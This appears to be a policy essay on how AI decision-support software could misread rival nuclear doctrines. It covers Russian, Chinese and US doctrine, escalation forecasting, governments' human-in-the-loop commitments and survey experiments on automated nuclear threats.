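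Suppose that, during a conventional war, Russia fires a few non-nuclear missiles at a NATO airfield. Staff at headquarters, working from English summaries, conclude that Russia has given up on deterrence and begun a much larger attack. One of them asks a language model to search Russian doctrine and military journals for the stated purposes of such strikes. The model finds the encyclopaedia's definition, displays the Russian text beside a literal translation, and generates another explanation, that the strike may itself be an attempt at deterrence, meant to frighten NATO into stopping.

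How the staff interpret a limited strike could greatly change their estimate of the chance of a larger attack. Suppose they had put that chance at 5 per cent before the strike. If they think a limited strike is 20 times as likely when a larger attack is coming as when it is not, their estimate rises to 51 per cent. If Russian forces also use limited strikes to stop a war from growing, the ratio might be only 2, and the estimate would be just under 10 per cent. The model does not show which estimate is right, but it gives the staff a reason to look for evidence that would distinguish the two readings, such as whether Moscow follows the strike with a pause and a demand or with attacks on air defences.

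A good Russia specialist would already know the term, so the tool would help most when no specialist is on duty or when there is too much to read. It would need the original texts, their dates and some indication of their authority, since a colonel's article carries less weight than a presidential decree. A model trained mostly on English writing about Russia might make the familiar mistake of translating *sderzhivanie* into the English idea of deterrence. Displaying the Russian passage would let a Russian speaker catch that mistake.

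Volunteers from the company Scale AI have built something similar for military planning exercises, an experimental language model called Hermes, according to an article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks. They adapted an exercise from the US Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting, in which teams plan how to deter an adversary, and gave the model doctrinal publications, open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence.

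### Forecasting and mapping escalation

Peters wants AI to estimate how an adversary would respond to a particular attack. His example is an American conventional strike that destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan. A model might give a 68 per cent chance that China would reply with large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance that it would do nothing, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the result as one input among others.

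The figures are illustrative. To produce real ones, Peters's model would need an account of Chinese decision-making, profiles of individual leaders, China's objectives, the forces on each side and how much each side believes is at stake. Intelligence agencies can count many of the forces, but Chinese leaders themselves might not know how much they would think was at stake until they had lost the base. Planners would have no way to check whether the 10 per cent should have been 1 or 30. Because the probabilities of the four responses add up to 100 per cent, the model assigns no probability to a response that nobody listed, such as a cyberattack on American power stations or a ceasefire offer.

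In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay argues that prediction is the wrong goal and that AI is better at mapping possible paths. Keay gives a language model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, requires it to weigh escalation against restraint, and runs each scenario hundreds of times under varying conditions. In these simulations, nuclear weapons tend to appear when a state is about to lose a regional conventional war, before its survival is in question. Keay reports that human tabletop exercises support this conclusion, but that support is weaker than it looks because the model had already been given lessons from wargames.

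The runs can be useful even though they don't give the probability of nuclear use in a real crisis, which would not necessarily be 30 per cent if 30 per cent of the runs ended that way. If A disperses its launchers as a warning in just a few runs, B's designers could notice that their software has no category for such a warning and add one. For misread doctrine, this makes Keay's use of AI more promising than Peters's, because mapping the possible paths can help even if nobody knows how likely each one is.

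### What one state can do alone

Zatsepina replies that the stabilising benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals seldom have. She expects AI to produce suspicion more often than cooperation.

This reply does not apply to all of these proposals. B does not need A's trust to train a program on rocket exhausts, read A's doctrine or rehearse a crisis with its own ministers. The CIA did not need a foreign president's permission to build a virtual version of that president. B's analysts do need to see how their tool reached its answer, but B can require its own engineers to make that visible without opening the software to A.

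| Benefit | What B can do alone | What depends on A |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Train detectors and compare sensors | Very little |
| A better reading of A's doctrine | Study published texts and past behaviour | Whether the texts are candid |
| Fewer provocative exercises | Check its own plans against estimated red lines | Confirmation of where the red lines are |
| Crisis training | Run simulations for its own leaders | Very little |
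| More time to decide | Process warnings faster | Whether A uses AI to act faster too |
| Verified arms control | Improve its monitoring tools | An agreement to verify |
| Trust between leaders | Prepare for talks | Willingness to talk |

One side could even stop the spiral of alerts without the other's help. In the earlier example, two tools drove each other's estimates up to 50 per cent in three rounds. Suppose B's tool instead treats A's second alert as a response to B's bombers and discounts it. B's estimate then stays at 1 per cent, B takes no second precaution, and A's tool has nothing new to count. A's estimate also stops at 1 per cent, although A's software is as faulty as before. But if A really is preparing to attack, B will have dismissed a true warning.

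Zatsepina's objection is much stronger when A reacts to the tool itself. Black and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell how much control people keep over a military system, and that a software update could change this overnight. A may therefore rush a decision because it fears that B's software has sped up B's decisions, even if B bought the software to slow them down. McDonnell and colleagues expect the United States, Russia and China all to seek faster decisions, and warn that this could leave each of them with less and less time to decide.

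Some uses of AI also reassure one side by frightening the other. Benjamin Zala, in another brief in Erskine's collection, argues that better pattern recognition could make a state more confident that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, giving it less reason to fire in haste. But Shanahan warns that if AI could reliably find an adversary's mobile launchers or submarines, the adversary might doubt its ability to retaliate and be more tempted to strike first. B can build such a tracking system alone and will understand A's movements better, but A may disperse its launchers more often because it knows B is watching.

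Easing that fear would require A's cooperation. Messmer recommends renewed talks among all nuclear-armed states on how they see AI's role in their forces. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. B could install a firebreak alone, but it would reassure A only if A had some reason to believe it was there.

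## The case that human control and cautious procedure contain the risk

A wrong estimate does no damage until somebody acts on it. B's leaders put their bombers on alert after reading a faulty report. If B had had a rule that no computer assessment could justify an alert without separate evidence, the same report might have led only to a meeting. People who hold the third view expect such rules and habits to matter more than the software.

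Horowitz, an American political scientist who worked on emerging military capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that many predictions of nuclear danger from AI assume that armed forces will act against their own interests. Commanders want weapons that work and that they control, and leaders in a crisis want to keep their choices open. In the United States, doubts about whether engineers can fully validate AI are already a major obstacle to its use in critical military systems. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, especially because it would carry nuclear weapons. "I like the man in the loop," he said. On this view, fear of a machine's mistakes may make governments careful.

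### Learning how far to trust a tool

Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, when automation bias is most dangerous. After accidents and disappointments, he expects them to trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, he thinks, their expectations will come to match what it can do.

Too little trust can also do harm. Leading Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loaders were already a mature technology, and their army probably fought worse as a result. A warning staff that distrusted good software might ignore it when it correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz thinks a little excess distrust could still help guard against automation bias in missile warning.

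This account fits launch detection well. After every space launch and missile test, B's staff can check whether their software recognised the rocket and adjust their trust accordingly. They have no comparable record for judging software that interprets A's intentions.

Testing before use would not fill that gap. B's engineers can check that the software meets its specification, but if the specification wrongly treats dispersal as a step towards attack, software with the same error will pass.

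A leader's distrust of the software also offers only limited protection. In the earlier example, the software put the chance of attack at 99 per cent when the true figure was 0.1 per cent. Suppose B's leader thinks there is only one chance in five that the software is right, and would otherwise put the chance of attack at 0.1 per cent. The leader's estimate is still about 20 per cent, 200 times too high.

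A rule about what B may do is more dependable, because it applies whatever the leader believes. B could forbid any bomber alert until a specialist on A has written down an innocent explanation for the evidence and the staff have looked for something that would distinguish that explanation from an attack. These steps take time, and Shanahan points out that leaders may have only minutes if they plan to launch on warning, but in other crises they may have days or weeks. B can probably accept a few hours' delay when the evidence is forty empty shelters, though not when radar shows missiles in flight. But the delay would leave B's bombers less ready if A really was about to attack.

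### Which governments will be careful

Horowitz expects some governments to be less cautious than others. A state that is confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has little reason to risk using unreliable software, but one that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has more. He suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might be tempted to automate. He also thinks Russia's sense of conventional inferiority to the United States could explain its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the underwater vehicle Poseidon.

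The type of government may matter too. Autocrats often distrust their own officers, and automating a task removes the risk that an officer who secretly opposes the regime will refuse to carry it out. Autocrats may at first dislike delegating power to machines, but Horowitz thinks distrust of their own people could eventually outweigh this reluctance.

If Horowitz is right, the most frightened governments will be the least cautious. That is a problem for the third view, because a frightened government is also more likely to mistake an exercise for preparation to attack. If B is cautious, it can stop a spiral of alerts by not responding to every move, but A's software could still misread B's first exercise.

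Horowitz presents all this as theory. He thinks it is too early to make even a weak empirical claim about how better algorithms will affect nuclear stability.

### Nuclear decisions and the information behind them

Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, shows why human control over a launch may not be enough. American doctrine distinguishes the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons from the equipment, communications, procedures and staff that make it possible. Exercising that authority involves managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to carry out the decision. B's program helps with monitoring by estimating whether A is about to attack, so B could keep AI out of deciding and directing and still use the program as before.

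It is also hard to say which systems count as supporting systems. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of them, and a great many ordinary military networks, sensors and platforms feed into them or could. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading.

Suppose an analyst in B uses a language model to summarize a week of speeches by A's officials, and the summary omits a minister's remark that the dispersal was a warning. Two days later, a colleague copies a paragraph from the summary into a briefing on nuclear options. Everyone at the briefing is human, but none of them knows that the paragraph came from a model's summary. Shanahan would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would give the leader a reason to ask for the speeches, though the briefing would still lack the minister's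 remark.

### What is in use in late 2026

Computers have helped to run nuclear forces for decades. According to *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* (2024), a study of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, nuclear command systems already include some older AI techniques. Current deep-learning models would bring different and larger problems. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but he thought indirect use was almost certain.

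Scharre and Depp reported in June 2026 that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continues in some areas, such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems, but the department is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It recently used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.

That is reassuring about the danger of a computer launching missiles, but less so about misread doctrine, because B's software made its mistake in intelligence analysis. The risk of misreading Iranian doctrine is high when software predicts how Iranian leaders will respond to a strike, and low when it sorts images of buildings.

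US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, has been more enthusiastic. In March 2025 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while people kept authority. A year later a new commander called AI and machine learning "now integral" to the mission because they help with "the analysis and interpretation of vast data streams", in testimony quoted in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026). This may not contradict Scharre and Depp, since the command can analyse large amounts of data without putting AI into its launch systems. But "interpretation" could cover anything from identifying a vehicle to judging why it moved.

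Less is known about Russia and China. In a September 2026 editorial for the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, Kimball wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to integrate AI into both conventional forces and nuclear command. This is a stronger claim than Shanahan made a year earlier. The 2021 recommendation that Zatsepina cites is evidence of Russian interest, but not of use. Outsiders know even less about what software China uses to interpret warnings.

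### What governments have promised

Governments have mostly responded by promising to keep a "human in the loop". SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025) describes this as the central point of all efforts to govern AI in nuclear weapons. Under a definition the US Defense Department adopted in 2012, a weapon has a human in the loop if a person must select and authorise each target. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it.

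The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which the group last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements from seven nuclear-armed states. It lists none from Israel or North Korea. The main commitments differ in scope:

| Date | Who | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | Its nuclear weapons, through "human political control", whatever AI its strategic systems use |
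| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| 2024 | States endorsing a summit document in South Korea, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan | The same actions |
| November 2024 | United States and China | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Fiscal year 2025 | US Congress, in the annual defence act | The execution of the president's decisions on nuclear use |
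| November 2025 | China | All relevant weapons systems, with people taking ultimate responsibility |
| February 2026 | India | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| 2026 | Russia | The nuclear field in general, where human judgment is to "play a decisive role" |
| May 2026 | United States | "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |

None of these is a treaty. The American law states as policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action, but it does not ban any particular system. Governments have also resisted some stronger wording. Shanahan notes that an early draft of the American-led Political Declaration on military AI promised human control over nuclear use, but the final version did not mention nuclear weapons. In a 2024 comment to the United Nations, Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human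 control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution adopted on 1 December 2025, went further than most of these promises. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, and expressed concern that AI could distort the setting in which leaders make decisions and shorten the time they have. The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved it in November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Russia and the United States voted against it, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, reported that every nuclear-weapon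 state opposed the resolution or abstained.

The split remained a year later. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

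### What the promises leave out

B could keep every promise in the table and still misread A. People designed B's software, an analyst read the result, and B's leader ordered the bombers onto alert. No computer was involved in a decision to use nuclear weapons. The US–China statement would not apply to B's software, because the software only estimates what A is doing.

The American, British and French promise appears to cover earlier steps too, since it applies to actions critical to "informing" a decision, and a warning estimate surely informs one. But it requires only that a person be involved, as B's analyst was. It did not require the analyst to know which assumption about dispersal had produced the figure, or to have time to question it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found little clarity about what states mean by "human control" or "human-in-the-loop",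 so one government might require a careful review and another just a signature. The Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice.

The Arms Control Association made a similar criticism before most of the recent declarations. Its *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argued that decision-support systems create new routes to escalation, and that the main efforts to reduce military AI risks do not adequately address them. Kimball's editorial calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient.

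Defenders of the third view can accept this criticism and ask for better procedures. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) stresses that an international agreement restricting AI would be hard to verify, and favours limits that states impose on themselves. Such limits could cover interpretation as well as launch. B could require each warning estimate to show the assumption that affected it most, and ban automated assessments from changing its forces' readiness. Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time to find any mistake.

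Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Cold War agreement used notification and information sharing to reduce misunderstandings about naval movements, and Horowitz credits it with a mild reduction in the risk of accidental conflict. A similar arrangement for missile launchers could help correct B's model. If A told B about routine dispersals in advance, B would build a record of how often launchers move when no attack is coming. But A could also announce a routine dispersal before a real attack, so B could not treat a notice as proof of peaceful intent.

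### A motive against caution

The third view assumes that leaders want to keep control of nuclear weapons. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) gives a reason some might want to give it up. An adversary may not believe a leader who threatens nuclear war over a limited dispute, because carrying out the threat would invite devastating retaliation. A computer programmed to fire would do so regardless of the retaliation. Handing it the decision is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, since the other driver now has to swerve.

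Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, President Vladimir Putin warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft but did not explicitly threaten a nuclear response. In the second, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the missiles or aircraft.

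In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public in September 2023, the explicit threats worked better than the vague one. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Participants put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when a computer would decide than when Putin would.

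That experiment used strong wording, including a statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz left this wording out of a second experiment with about 1,060 members of the public and a third with 117 members of Parliament. All three experiments gave some evidence that automation made threats more credible or effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz call it "somewhat inconsistent".

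*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) concludes that states may be tempted to build such systems to coerce their rivals. Its experiments measured how people respond to such a threat on paper, not whether a leader would risk making it. They also made the threat unusually easy to believe, since participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have to persuade its rival of that. Among the public, automated threats also increased support for military spending compared with a vague warning, which a government trying to intimidate its neighbours might not welcome.

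These findings are in some tension with Horowitz's own case for caution, which holds that leaders avoid tying their hands so that they can control escalation. In these findings, leaders automate a threat in order to tie their hands. Both accounts may be true of different leaders, or of the same leader in different crises. A government content with its borders gains little from an automated threat, but one that has just invaded a neighbour might gain a good deal.

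The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with a system called Perimeter or Dead Hand, although experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not contact the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a bunker. It was designed to retaliate after an attack, and a person still made the final decision. A government could therefore build a similar system and plausibly claim to have kept a human in the loop.

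A threat to launch automatically would make misreading much more dangerous. Suppose A announces that its computers will launch if B's strike aircraft approach the strait. B sends patrol aircraft to look for a missing ship, and A's software classifies them as the start of an air attack. In the earlier examples, a leader could still doubt the software's interpretation before anyone fired, but A has deliberately removed that chance to make its threat believable.

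### Where the three views part

The disagreement between the three views comes down largely to five questions of fact:

1. **How far do nuclear doctrines differ?** If most nuclear-armed states mean much the same thing by dispersing launchers or alerting bombers, software built on one side's assumptions will often be right about the other. If they differ in ways that outsiders understand well, designers can correct for the differences. Zatsepina's argument is most worrying if the differences are large and outsiders know them poorly.

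2. **What does the Soviet case show?** In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer model to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Critics of automation see a program that strengthened a false fear. The case would support them less if Soviet leaders already held that fear and paid the program little attention.

3. **How do present models read opponents?** Hopes for automated second opinions depend on language models noticing when a rival is frightened or bluffing. If they project the same motives onto every country, a second opinion could simply repeat the staff's mistake.

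4. **Do people catch a machine's errors?** Human control protects B only if the human sometimes disagrees with the software for good reasons. Automation bias and lack of time make that less likely, and a person who shares the software's assumption may see nothing to correct.

5. **Can anyone find a wrong assumption in advance?** Horowitz relies partly on military testing, and Kimball and others want governments to review their nuclear systems before a crisis. Such reviews can look for faulty sensors and insecure networks. To find B's mistake, they would also have to ask why A moves its launchers, and include someone able to give an answer that B's designers had not thought of.

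## How far nuclear doctrines differ and how well outsiders know them

To check B's software, a reviewer would have to find out why A moves its launchers, and A's published doctrine is the obvious place to start. Real nuclear-armed states publish such texts, and they agree on some points. According to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the leaders of Russia, China and the United States met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. But governments that sincerely want to avoid nuclear war can still differ on what a missile alert is for.

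### Russia: holding an opponent back

The Norwegian scholar Kristin Ven Bruusgaard, whom Zatsepina cites, translates the Russian term *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie* as "strategic restraining". Dmitry Adamsky, an Israeli specialist on Russian strategy, finds that the English word "deterrence" centres on fear, while the Russian word implies active effort and even pre-emptive action. A state that restrains its opponent in this sense may already be acting against it, for example by jamming its satellites.

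Russia uses far more than nuclear weapons for deterrence. Its current policy, the Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), which President Putin approved on 19 November 2024, relies on "the totality of the military might" of the country and combines military steps with diplomatic, economic and information measures. Russian planners could intend a trade embargo, a naval exercise and a computer intrusion as one message, while a Western ministry might send them to three separate offices.

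The Fundamentals make it an official Russian principle to maintain "uncertainty for a potential adversary in terms of scale, time, and place" of possible nuclear use. TASS, the Russian state news agency, points out that the text also does not separate strategic from tactical nuclear weapons. TASS takes this as a sign that all of them serve one deterrent purpose. If a program gives an exact threshold for Russian nuclear use, its designers must have taken that threshold from another source.

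Russia's president may also tell other governments that Russia is ready to use nuclear weapons, or that he has decided to use them. The same words could be honest notice of an attack or a last attempt to prevent one.

Translation adds a further difficulty. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), an informal translation from the US Naval War College, differs from Moscow's own English in ways that matter for interpreting signals:

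| Subject | Moscow's English | Naval War College's English |
|---|---|---|
| What Russia reserves the right to do with nuclear weapons | "employ" them | "deploy" them |
| What an adversary might do to vital Russian sites | "actions … affecting" them | "a strike" on them |
| What an adversary should face | "uncertainty" | "unpredictability" |
| Which forces stay ready | a "designated part" | a "designated division" |

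The Russian verb in the first row, *primenit'*, means "to use", but in military English "to deploy" a weapon often means only to move it into position. A human reader would probably work out the meaning from the rest of the paragraph, but a program that matched phrases might treat a Russian statement about firing weapons as one about moving them. The second row matters for cyber operations because hacking a command post would affect it without being a strike in the usual sense. The Naval War College prints the Russian original with its translation, so a Russian speaker can check each case.

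### Reflexive control

Russian military theorists also write about reflexive control, which means shaping what an opponent perceives so that it chooses, for its own reasons, what Russia wants. Suppose Russia wanted NATO to keep its fighters at home. Instead of threatening to shoot them down, it could let NATO's satellites see signs of an attack on the fighters' home bases. Commanders would then hold the fighters back to defend the bases, and NATO would think it had made a sensible decision of its own. Zatsepina stresses that reflexive control takes a deep understanding of how the opponent processes information and makes decisions.

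A program that always gives an indicator the same weight is easier to manipulate than a committee whose members argue. Suppose B's original assumption had been right, and A dispersed its launchers in only 2 per cent of the crises in which it did not intend to attack. A dispersal would then have correctly raised the estimated chance of attack from 1 per cent to 31 per cent. If A learns how the software works and begins dispersing launchers in 30 per cent of such crises to frighten B, the likelihood ratio falls from 45 to 3, and a dispersal should raise the estimate only to about 3 per cent. B's software will keep showing 31 per cent until somebody changes it.

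Russian writing on reflexive control is well documented, but the use of reflexive control in a particular crisis is much harder to prove, because when it succeeds, the victim appears to have chosen freely. The idea can also mislead analysts, since one who expects deception everywhere can see it whether launchers are in the forest or in their shelters.

### China: deterring and compelling with one word

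Since its first nuclear test, in October 1964, China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances. A Chinese government white paper repeated the promise in November 2025. Russia and the United States both reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first, so this is the widest gap between the three countries' stated doctrines.

Translators usually render the Chinese word *weishe* as "deterrence". American theorists distinguish deterrence, which discourages an opponent from acting, from compellence, which pushes an opponent to do something or to undo what it has done. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by China's Academy of Military Science, uses *weishe* to cover both. Suppose China puts missiles on alert while American warships are in the Taiwan Strait. American staff who think only of deterrence will ask what China is warning them not to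 do next, and may decide that keeping the ships where they are is safe and neutral. If China meant to make the ships leave, its leaders will see that decision as a refusal.

A 2004 textbook for China's missile troops, *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, describes ways to put pressure on an adversary, including raising the readiness of missiles and holding launch exercises. Either could also be a step towards a real launch. Because the book was written for Chinese officers rather than foreigners, it is better evidence of military thinking than a white paper. But it is more than twenty years old, and China's nuclear force was far smaller then.

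Chinese strategists have written a lot about controlling escalation. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel studied their texts and interviewed Chinese specialists for *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019). They found that Chinese strategists doubted anyone could keep a nuclear war limited, but were fairly confident of keeping a conventional war from turning nuclear. They worried about that confidence. A government that expects a conventional war to stay conventional may take risks in it that look reckless to an opponent who expects otherwise.

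China's practice is also changing. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military, including the December 2025 report, describe work on what Chinese writers call "early warning counterstrike". Under this posture, China would launch after its satellites and radars detected incoming missiles but before those missiles exploded. This is compatible with a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, provided the warning is correct, but it would require keeping warheads on some missiles at all times. A foreign automated system that assumes China still stores its warheads separately could classify the routine mounting of warheads on missiles as preparation for an attack.

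In its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the US Department of Defense expected China to have at least 1,000 deliverable warheads by 2030 but called the final shape of China's forces and strategy uncertain. The department thought a larger arsenal could give China new options for coercion, but that judgment about capability leaves open what Chinese leaders intend.

### The United States: public policy and secret guidance

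The public part of American nuclear doctrine is declaratory policy, in which the government says when it might use nuclear weapons. Employment guidance, which sets out what commanders should plan for, is mostly classified.

The public part of American doctrine is fairly stable. The Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review gave nuclear weapons three roles: to deter strategic attacks, to reassure allies and to achieve American objectives if deterrence fails. It said the United States would consider using them only in "extreme circumstances", a phrase also used in the first Trump administration's 2018 review. In March 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators that he liked the 2018 declaratory policy and planned no new formal review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). The 2018 policy leaves open the possibility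 of an American first strike.

The secret part of American nuclear doctrine is changing. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) reports that Colby announced a review of nuclear employment guidance in August and that the Pentagon will not publish the result. Officials want more limited options, which probably means more short-range, lower-yield weapons. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, wants a variety of launchers in each region, partly to create "ambiguity" for adversaries about what is there. He expects this to make them less willing to use nuclear weapons. The ambiguity would also mean that their warning software could not reliably identify which American launchers carried nuclear missiles.

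The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) observes that Defense Department officials Colby and Correll gave little indication of whether the new options are for starting a nuclear exchange or responding to one. A Russian or Chinese designer of warning systems needs to know which, because it determines whether the system should treat the arrival of such weapons in a region as a sign of attack.

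The review may also reduce the emphasis on damage limitation, meaning plans to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before it can fire them. Washington has traditionally refused Chinese requests to accept that each country is vulnerable to the other. Colby came close to accepting this mutual vulnerability in August when he said neither could "absolutely dominate". If American planners give up the aim of disarming China, some American moves will become less threatening. But because the new guidance is secret, the designers of Chinese warning software might not believe a public announcement of the change.

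American planners have the same problem in reverse, because their plans already depend on models of adversaries. In its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review Fact Sheet* (2022), the Department of Defense promised approaches for each country that reflect the department's "best understanding of adversary decision-making and perceptions".

### Three acts under three doctrines

The table applies these doctrines to three acts that a warning system might observe. Unless noted otherwise, the entries on readiness and exercises describe what a state may mean by its own act. The entries on the radar attack describe how the radar's owner may interpret it. "Documented" means that the point appears in an official text, a military textbook or the public record, and "inferred" means that it is a conclusion drawn from such sources.

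| Act | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised missile readiness | **Documented:** Putin ordered it in February 2022 and no nuclear use followed. **Inferred:** pressure on outsiders to stay away. | **Documented:** a textbook way to apply *weishe*. **Inferred:** a demand, or a routine part of launching on warning. | **Inferred:** protection of the missiles, reassurance of an ally or preparation for a limited strike. |
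| Conventional strike on a radar that also serves nuclear warning | **Documented:** may meet an official condition for nuclear use. **Inferred:** the start of an attempt to disarm Russia. | **Documented:** the promise not to go first still applies. **Inferred:** the start of an attempt to disarm China, especially if it relies on launching on warning. | **Documented:** may count as "extreme circumstances". **Inferred:** an attempt to blind the country before a missile attack. |
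| Large missile exercise | **Documented:** Russia counts a rival's large exercises near its borders as a military risk. **Inferred:** its own may be training or pressure. | **Documented:** launch exercises are a textbook way to apply *weishe*. **Inferred:** a demand may come with them. | **Documented:** reassuring allies is an official role of nuclear weapons. **Inferred:** an exercise may serve that role as well as training. |

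Russia and the United States have the most similar positions on attacks against warning radars. Russia's condition for nuclear use covers actions that affect important state or military sites if losing those sites "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, quotes the matching American passage from 2018, which includes non-nuclear attacks on "warning and attack assessment capabilities". An American designer who assumed that Moscow would treat such an attack as Washington would might be roughly right, although mirror-imaging of this kind is a bad method.

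Readiness and exercises are harder to interpret, because all three states might use them for several purposes. A designer can use official texts to help list those purposes, but cannot get the likelihood ratio from those texts.

### The dispute over "escalate to de-escalate"

American officials and analysts use the phrase "escalate to de-escalate" for an alleged Russian plan to fire one or a few nuclear weapons in a regional war to make NATO stop fighting. In one version, Russia seizes territory quickly and then uses a low-yield weapon to keep it. The American president would then have to choose between doing nothing and replying with much larger weapons. This supposed "yield gap" is one argument for the new American options.

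Those who believe Russia has this plan can point to its weapons as well as its texts. In 2022 the US Department of Defense estimated that Russia had up to 2,000 non-strategic warheads and thought Moscow might use them to win a war on its borders or to avoid losing one. The American scholar Matthew Kroenig, whom Zatsepina cites, argues that Russia sees limited nuclear use, including first use, as a workable way to coerce NATO. One aim in the Fundamentals is to prevent escalation in a war and end it "on terms acceptable to the Russian Federation".

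In a passage Zatsepina quotes, Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, two American specialists on the Russian military, dispute that Russian strategy assumes the United States is "hamstrung by an asymmetry of yields". Russian planners instead count on Washington having less at stake in a distant regional war, and they keep low-yield weapons for flexibility as a war grows worse. If they are right, Russian leaders might still use a nuclear weapon to stop a war, but more American low-yield weapons would do little to dissuade them.

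Colby (2026) now accepts much of the premise that Kofman and Fink attribute to Moscow. In *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, he warned American officers that they could not assume "the balance of resolve" would favour the United States, especially in wars close to an adversary's territory. His remedy still includes more limited nuclear options.

The wording of the Fundamentals does not settle the dispute. Russia calls nuclear use "an extreme and compelled measure", which counts against a plan to fire early. It also defines nuclear deterrence as lasting "up to the beginning of nuclear weapons employment", so a nuclear strike meant to frighten NATO into stopping would fall outside that definition, though it might fit the broader idea of strategic restraining. The Russian aim of ending wars on acceptable terms is almost the same as one in the American review, which says that if deterrence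 failed, the United States would try to end the conflict "on the best achievable terms" for itself and its allies. If the Russian sentence is taken as proof of a plan for early nuclear use, a Russian analyst could read the American one the same way.

The published evidence supports a weaker claim than the slogan: Russia wants to be able to use force, including nuclear force, to stop a war from going badly, and it wants NATO to be unsure when it would do so. The texts were written to leave open whether its leaders would use nuclear weapons early.

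A designer's choice between the two accounts changes which events count as warning signs. If Russia plans to protect quick gains with a nuclear strike, the danger is greatest after a successful Russian advance. If its leaders would use nuclear weapons only to avoid a disastrous defeat, the danger is greatest when NATO is winning. Software built on the first account could reassure NATO commanders just as their own offensive was making nuclear use more likely.

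### What American analysts got wrong about the Soviet Union

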